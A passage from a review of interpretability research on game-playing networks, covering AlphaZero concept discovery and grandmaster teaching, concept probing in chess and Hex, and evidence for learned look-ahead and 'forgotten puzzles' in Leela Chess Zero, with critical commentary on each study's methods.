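A vector of zeros meets this condition, so in practice the left side has to be larger by some margin. Suppose one activation is 3, 4 and 5 along the preferred line and 2, 2 and 1 along the rejected one. A vector with one weight, on that activation, meets the condition, and the minimisation selects it over a vector with weights spread across many less informative activations. The inequality is reversed for plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. Schut and colleagues also added rejected lines that branch off one or more moves later, to make the vector less dependent on a single comparison.

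One position gives far fewer inequalities than the 16,384 weights in a layer, so some vector will nearly always fit them, even if no general idea is behind the move. The method therefore depends heavily on its two filters.

One filter tests whether a concept can be taught to another network. Schut and colleagues searched for other positions where the concept's vector separates the preferred line from a rejected one, and called these prototypes. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the best moves. They trained it to imitate the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

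Students trained on prototypes learned the concept's test positions faster than the control students. But they also did better on random positions, even though the control students had trained on that kind of position. The prototypes may partly be better teaching material in general, perhaps because their moves are more instructive, so some of the improvement may have little to do with the particular concept.

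The other filter tests for novelty. Schut and colleagues collected activations from a layer near the end of the network, for both AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games. They summarised each collection by a set of basis directions and measured how well $k$ directions from each set could reconstruct the concept vector. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed it better for every $k$ they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

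AlphaZero's games spanned slightly more dimensions in that layer (8,269 against 7,857). But the concept vectors came from positions in AlphaZero's games, so they should fit those games' activations somewhat better even if a grandmaster would find the concept familiar. The filter measures novelty relative to a sample of games, which is only a rough substitute for novelty to people.

### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

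Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept, and had to find the best continuation. They next studied AlphaZero's solutions to these puzzles, then tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first or last stage at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

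| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, and they rose on eight concepts and fell on two, for a total gain of 11, so the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least about 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors, not seven. It is still unlikely to be pure chance, but the evidence is much weaker than the published standard error suggests.

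A bigger problem is that the grandmasters had no equivalent of the control students. Nobody gave a comparable player random AlphaZero positions to study. Seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues, who describe the trial as a proof of concept, acknowledge this but argue that players at this level already look for unobvious ideas. That is plausible, but they could have tested it with a second set of puzzles from concepts the grandmasters hadn't been taught.

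One concept shows how hard the results are to put into words. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, provoking a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later, this weakness let AlphaZero sacrifice its queen for a knight and a bishop. In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. The researchers describe the common idea as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, but admit that it isn't obvious what makes the examples a single concept. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards, so people may be able to learn something from the examples that they can't name.

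### Does a decodable concept matter to play?

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure correlation, so a probe for "can capture the queen" may respond to something else that accompanies such captures. Testing this by editing the board is difficult because chess concepts depend on each other. Removing the possibility of capturing a queen can put a king in check or change several other concepts at once, a "fat-hand" intervention of the kind Atrey and colleagues warned about in Atari games. Editing the activations avoids this problem but may produce values that never occur in play.

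*Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2024) measures a concept's importance another way. The researchers used a newer version of Stockfish, which evaluates positions with a small neural network. For each concept, they removed every position containing it from the training data and trained a network on the rest. They then used games between the resulting programs to measure how much weaker each one was. The bishop pair is important, for example, if a program loses many more games when trained without positions in which only one player has both bishops.

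They did this for six concepts. Some, such as whether only one side has a queen, should matter a great deal. Another, having exactly five pawns on dark squares, was a control chosen because it shouldn't matter. They then compared each concept's importance with how well three kinds of probe could decode it: a linear one, a small neural network and a set of decision trees.

They conclude that the accuracy of a linear probe is a "somewhat unreliable" guide to a concept's importance. They recommend more flexible probes and suggest also probing the networks trained without the concept. If a probe decodes the bishop pair equally well from a network that never saw a position where only one side had it, the probe's accuracy is weak evidence of what training on such positions contributed. In a related thesis, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson (2024) describes the correlation between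 probing results and importance as only moderate.

Six concepts are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The measure of importance also has a weakness, because hiding all positions where only one side has a queen hides everything else about those positions, including how to win them. The program may then play worse because it lacks experience with a common type of position, even if it never used the concept. Removing the concept's direction from a trained network would be a different test and might rank the concepts differently.

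In smaller versions of chess, how well probes detect a concept does not always match how well the agent plays. *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2022) trained AlphaZero-style agents on 4-by-5 and 6-by-6 boards. On the smaller board, perfect play leads to a draw, and the agent drew almost all its games. Yet probes found only a weak representation of whether it was in check, even though that determines which moves are legal. On the larger board, probes could detect a material advantage and a threat of checkmate before the network had trained, so detecting them after training would not by itself show that the network had learned them. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute the early detection to the network's size and to connections that carry the input past each layer.

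### Hex: probes paired with tests of play

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagonal cells, and the winner is the first to connect their two edges. Players learn to recognise patterns. The simplest is the bridge, in which two pieces of the same colour have two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one cell, the player can take the other, so the pieces are effectively connected.

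In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), Lovering, Forde and colleagues studied nine such concepts in an AlphaZero-style agent on a 9 by 9 board. They trained linear probes to tell boards with a pattern from boards where its pieces had been scattered. As a control, they applied the same rearrangement to the cells of every board, which keeps the information but destroys the patterns. They then trained probes on the rearranged boards and subtracted their accuracy from that of the original probes.

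They also built 100 boards per concept to test whether the agent could use it. In the bridge test, the opponent plays into one of the bridge's two cells, and the agent loses the game unless it replies in the other. The agent passes the dead-cell test if it never plays in a dead cell, which can't affect the result whoever fills it.

By the end of training, the probes detected the concepts well, and the agent could use every concept that helps to connect pieces. Lovering and colleagues report that the results of the probes and the tests of play were generally consistent, differing mainly in timing. With search on, the agent began to pass the tests of play before the network encoded the concepts. The network's own move probabilities caught up later, as it learned to predict the moves that search chose.

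This disagreement makes sense because a search can find the saving reply to an attack on a bridge by trying it out. An agent may therefore handle bridges correctly without its network representing them. A researcher who tested only the complete program would credit the network with the concept too early. The same could happen with AlphaZero in chess, which is a reason to test the network's moves with the search turned off.

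Even the agreement at the end of training does not settle the causal question. Lovering and colleagues did not check whether the agent misplays a bridge on the particular boards where the probe fails to find one. All the connection tests also require the agent to stop an opponent who is about to win, so an agent with a general rule for blocking might pass several of them, although the tested agent's success rates did differ somewhat between concepts.

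### Why human concepts fade in later layers

Concepts also appear at different depths. In Hex, the probes worked best in the final layers when a pattern could win the game at once, and in the middle layers when it was useful only in the long run. Pálsson and Björnsson describe a study of Go in which Tomlin and colleagues took concepts from commentators' words. Probes decoded these concepts best in later layers, while simple patterns of stones were easier to decode in earlier ones.

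In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level and found that human concepts became harder to decode in deeper layers. Early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away) with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in deeper layers. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift towards "alien" representations.

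AlphaZero's scores for threats showed a similar decline, and McGrath and colleagues offered a more ordinary explanation. A network may use a concept in an intermediate step and then discard it, since the last layers only have to produce a move and a value. It may also keep the information in a form that a linear probe can't detect. In either case, the concept could still be essential to the network's choice. To test this, researchers could remove the direction for a concept such as a knight outpost from an early layer and see whether the network stops choosing moves that depend on it. If its moves stay the same, the early layer may have represented the concept even though the network didn't need it to choose a move.

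## Leela Chess Zero: looking ahead, and overriding what was found

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with a tree search. Several researchers have studied the network with the search switched off to find out whether it represents moves beyond the next one.

### One list of activations per square

The most-studied version is a transformer with 15 layers and roughly 100 million weights. It keeps 768 activations for each of the 64 squares, a design that *Chessformer* (2026) describes as well suited to interpretability. Each layer has two parts. In the first, the squares exchange information through 24 attention heads. Each head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares, which set how much one square takes from the other. The second, the feed-forward part, processes each square separately. At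 the end, the network scores each move using only the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, then converts the scores into probabilities.

A slightly smaller Leela network, playing without search, reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. This makes it far stronger than most amateurs, though weaker than the best human players.

This version learned to predict how often an earlier network's search had examined each move, rather than learning from its own games. Any look-ahead inside it may therefore be a compressed form of the search it learned to imitate. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports the same kind of training for a newer Leela network. The Sokoban agent, by contrast, learned only from rewards.

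### One puzzle, three tests

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning line. They dropped those that a tiny network with 390,000 weights could solve and those that Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500. They count each player's turn as one move, so the opponent's reply is move 2 and the player's second move is move 3.

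In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, and Black has to take it with a pawn. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. If the network looks ahead, its preference for the knight move should depend on information about h4.

The first test was activation patching. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the position, here on h6, that spoiled the knight move. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela but barely affected the tiny network, so that the difference would be hard to notice without looking ahead. They then patched activations from the altered position into the run on the original one, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the effect on the log odds of the right move,

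$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the probability the network gives that move.

In the example, h6 mattered most in an early layer, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late ones. Over the whole dataset, patching the landing square of move 3 in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the most influential unrelated square in each puzzle, whose average effect was only 0.55.

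The second test removed a single attention link. Head 12 in layer 12 often passes information from the landing square of move 3 to the landing square of move 1. In the example, this link carries information from h4 to g6. Setting it to zero changes one of about 1.5 million attention weights. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 links together had much less effect. In most puzzles, though, removing the single link lowered the log odds by less than 1.5, so the information probably has other routes.

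The third test was a probe. It receives the landing square of move 1, called $t_1$, and gives every square $y$ a score

$$(U h_y)^\top (V h_{t_1}) + c,$$

where $h_y$ is the list of activations at square $y$, and training sets $U$, $V$ and $c$. Given g6, the probe should give h4 the highest score. It found the right square in 92% of puzzles, while the same probe on a network with random weights managed 15%. Because the probe is told the first move, it could be working out some of the continuation itself. A harder baseline would be the tiny network, which understands some chess but can't solve these puzzles. Still, the probe's accuracy mostly rose from layer to layer, which suggests that Leela does much of the work.

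Jenner and colleagues also looked for signs that the network examines what a future move would lead to. They found 78 heads whose links follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. If move 3 was a rook move, for example, they cut the links in the rook heads that carry information out of its landing square, except the link back to the square the rook came from. The network could then still represent the move but was less able to use its consequences. They tested only puzzles that continue after move 3. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these, while cutting the same links in heads for other pieces had little effect. Cutting the single link had an effect of that size in far fewer puzzles, so this evidence is broader.

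### Longer lines and second choices

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended these tests to moves 5 and 7. Patching the landing square of move 5 had a clear effect in many puzzles. Move 7 seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead, since patching its landing square had only a small effect and a probe for it did only slightly better than one on a random network.

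The effect was strongest when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player's next move went to a different square, and weakest when the player recaptured. This pattern held for moves 1 to 3 and for moves 3 to 5, so the network seems to reuse one mechanism at different distances. Head 12 in layer 12 mattered more in lines that end in checkmate, and another head in the same layer mattered more in lines that don't.

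Neither study found much direct effect from patching the opponent's moves, although Cruz's probes could decode those moves. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the opponent's replies in their puzzles were usually obvious.

Cruz also tested whether the network considers more than one line. The test used puzzles in which Leela assigns at least 30% probability to each of two first moves and high probability to one continuation of each. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the landing square of move 3 in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers both lines.

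The probabilities have to add up to 1, however, so weakening one of two leading moves will almost always strengthen the other. The result supports the view that each first move draws on its own continuation, but it doesn't show that the network compares the two lines before the last step, when it turns scores into probabilities. Head 12 also seemed to handle the two lines separately. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke down the network's attention and feed-forward parts into sparse components and also reported parallel reasoning, which they connect to the way the network scores moves.

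### Reading a move from every layer

Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that Leela solves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines what happens when Leela fails. It uses the logit lens, a method that sends the activations of a middle layer to the network's output, skipping the remaining layers.

In Leela, each part of a layer updates the activations $h$ by

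$$h \leftarrow N\bigl(a\,h + f(h)\bigr),$$

where $f$ is the attention or feed-forward part, $a$ is a constant and $N$ rescales the result. To read layer $k$, Sandmann and colleagues set $f$ to zero in all later layers but kept the rescaling, so that the output part received activations on roughly the scale it expects. Nothing in this procedure is trained, so unlike a probe it can't learn the answer by itself.

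Chess games between the layers served as a check that the resulting choices made sense. The layers are numbered 0 to 14. Layer 5 had a rating of 993, layer 10 had 1,082, layer 13 had 1,670 and the full network had 2,268, so the last layer alone adds about 600 points.

### Forgotten puzzles

The last layer also loses some correct answers. In one puzzle, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check, and mate on the next move. The table shows how the probabilities change for this capture and for the queen retreat the network chooses instead.

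| Read after | Queen takes on f1 | Queen retreats to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.0% |
| Layer 5 | 66.5% | 0.0% |
| Layer 10 | 59.3% | 0.0% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Layer 14 (final output) | 5.8% | 37.0% |

Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They applied filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, except that they kept puzzles in which the right move was the top choice at some middle layer but not in the final output. They also required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones under the same filters. Forgetting is rarer in an ordinary mix of puzzles, where their results imply that about 450 of 10,000 were forgotten.

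A middle layer may also produce the right move only because it favours moves of that type. In the example, the capture already had 45.7% after layer 0, probably because early layers favour captures in general. Of the solutions to the forgotten puzzles, 77.9% are captures and 76.9% give check, so a layer that favoured all such moves would often be right by luck.

To see whether look-ahead was involved, Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three tests on the forgotten puzzles. The results resembled those for solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects:

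- Patching the landing square of move 3 again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. By their criterion, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the puzzles they could test, where chance would give about 5%.
- Cutting the link in head 12 lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In the queen puzzle, it reduced the probability of the right move from 5.8% to 1.0%.
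- The probe found the landing square of move 3 in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones.

They also measured how often a middle layer needed look-ahead to find the right move. They took 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first in layer 13. Cutting the one link removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 links. Cutting a second link in another head as well raised the figure to 44.4%. These are lower bounds, since the information may also travel by other routes. But it is still possible that in many forgotten puzzles the middle layers would have found the move without look-ahead.

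In 68.3% of cases, the network replaced the solution with a quiet move, one without a capture or check. In the general set, 57% of forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of solved ones. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last attention sublayer, so the last feed-forward sublayer must have displaced it.

### What the value output knew

The network has a second output, which estimates the chances of winning, drawing and losing. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move the network chose. In the queen puzzle, it gave Black a 99.8% chance of winning after the capture and 0.3% after the retreat.

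To get these figures, Sandmann and colleagues made each move on the board and ran the network again, so the value output evaluated a new position in which the hard first move had already been made. For the original position, it gave Black only a 1.4% chance of winning. In two other forgotten puzzles that they describe in detail, the estimates were 8.3% and 20.0%. If the network had fully worked out the win, all three should have been close to 100%. The figures obtained after each move therefore don't show that the network had identified the right move and played another.

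Jenner and colleagues report that their evidence for look-ahead in solved puzzles also holds for the value output. In these forgotten examples, the middle layers chose the correct move and the network represented its continuation, but the value output did not reflect that the position was winning. "Solved internally" therefore seems too strong, at least for these examples.

Sandmann and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that the training data favored the quiet moves. They ran the search that produces Leela's training data on the forgotten puzzles. On average, 93.1% of its visits went to the right move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solution. With enough search, the complete program also finds the right move, but it has to examine more positions than it would using the move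 probabilities from layer 13.

### Steering against safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe moves because these are usually best in normal games. They measured this with terms from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, the source of many of the concepts in the AlphaZero study. For a concept $c$, such as the safety of the player's own king, a layer's preference is

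$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl[c(s_m) - c(s)\bigr],$$

where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives to move $m$, $s$ is the current position and $s_m$ is the position after the move. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a retreat improves king safety by 20 points and a sacrifice worsens it by 50. A layer that gives them 80% and 20% has a preference of 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 50 = 6. A layer that gives them 50% each has a preference of −15.

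Early and middle layers favoured moves that threaten the opponent, while later layers put more weight on protecting the player's king and reducing the opponent's threats.

To test whether this shift causes the forgetting, they calculated how the activations in a layer would have to change to increase the final output's preference for a concept. They averaged this direction over positions from general play, without using any puzzles, and added a multiple of it to the activations:

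$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}.$$

Here $g$ is the average direction, $\bar{n}$ is the typical length of the activation vector in that layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ steers against the concept.

The best setting, at layer 13 with $\alpha = -0.5$, reduced the network's tendency to limit the opponent's threats and recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On the general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. When the strength was chosen on half of the puzzles and tested on the other half, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. Random directions tuned the same way did much worse, so the improvement is not just a side effect of disturbing the network.

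The 71.7% is less impressive than it looks, because the network had failed every puzzle in that set and steering could only improve the result. The edit is also large, at half the typical length of the activations.

The strongest reason for doubt is that the same setting solved 34.4% of the general-set puzzles that no layer had solved before, where the last layer had no correct choice to override. Steering may work largely by making the network more aggressive, which helps because puzzle solutions are often sacrifices or checks. Steering with other concepts also helped more than steering in random directions, though less than steering with the concepts most closely related to safety.

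Steering therefore shows that a push towards riskier moves is often enough to restore the solution, but not that a preference for safety displaced it. One way to test this would be to remove only the components of the last feed-forward part that lower the probability of sacrifices. If the explanation is right, the network should then solve the forgotten puzzles but still fail those that no layer solved. A second check would be to test the altered network on positions where a quiet move is the only good one, since it would miss more of them if the removal had merely made it more aggressive.

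Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't explained how the network implements the preference and that Stockfish's concepts may not match the network's own. They found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but tested the causes in only one.

### An algorithm inside the network may not decide the move

The forgetting matters for any explanation of an agent, even if its cause remains uncertain. If a researcher had studied only the look-ahead in the queen puzzle, the probe, the patching and the attention link might all have supported the explanation that the network finds the mate and therefore plays the capture, when it actually retreats the queen.

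The usual causal tests don't rule out this mistake, because they measure a change in probability, and a component can change a move's probability without determining which move ranks first. Cutting the link in the queen puzzle lowered the probability of the capture from 5.8% to 1.0%, so the link clearly has an effect, but the capture wasn't the network's top choice before or after the cut.

An explanation of a choice should therefore also identify what else contributes to the output and which contribution determines the choice. Leela's last layer discards some correct puzzle solutions, but it also adds about 600 rating points, so removing it to recover those solutions would make Leela a much weaker player. A wrong move also doesn't prove that the network can't find the right one.

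### Does Leela plan, and how often does it look ahead?

In the Sokoban studies, planning meant forming plans, evaluating them by their predicted consequences and acting on them. Leela meets the first condition at least in part, since it represents the player's future moves in some positions. The heads that follow piece movements are evidence that it meets the second, because cutting them stops the network from using the consequences of a future move. But Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines, and Cruz, who did look at alternatives, says the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

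The evidence on the third condition is also weaker than in Sokoban, where researchers wrote a different route into the network and the agent followed it. The tests on Leela remove or disrupt information about a future move but don't replace it with another move, so "look-ahead" is the safer description for now. A closer equivalent to the Sokoban test would make the network represent a different move 3 and check whether it switches to the first move that prepares it.

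The choice of puzzles also makes look-ahead seem more common than it probably is. Jenner and colleagues kept only 2.5% of their original puzzles, and they say that Leela may not look ahead in every position. Their filters favour sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones. In the other 17%, the effects were generally much weaker, and the single link in head 12 mattered less than the head's other links combined.

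They studied only solved puzzles because, when Leela fails, it might be following any of many wrong lines, and a researcher doesn't know which one to look for. Sandmann and colleagues partly got around this by looking for the correct line in failed puzzles, but they too selected hard puzzles in which some layer had found the right move. Neither dataset can show how often the network looks ahead in a normal game.

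That would be difficult to measure with the same tools, because in a quiet position several moves may be equally good and the opponent may have several reasonable replies, so there is no single future square to patch. One could instead cut the links out of many possible landing squares in positions from ordinary games, and check whether the network's chosen move changes more often than when the same number of random links are cut. This would still miss look-ahead that doesn't use those links.
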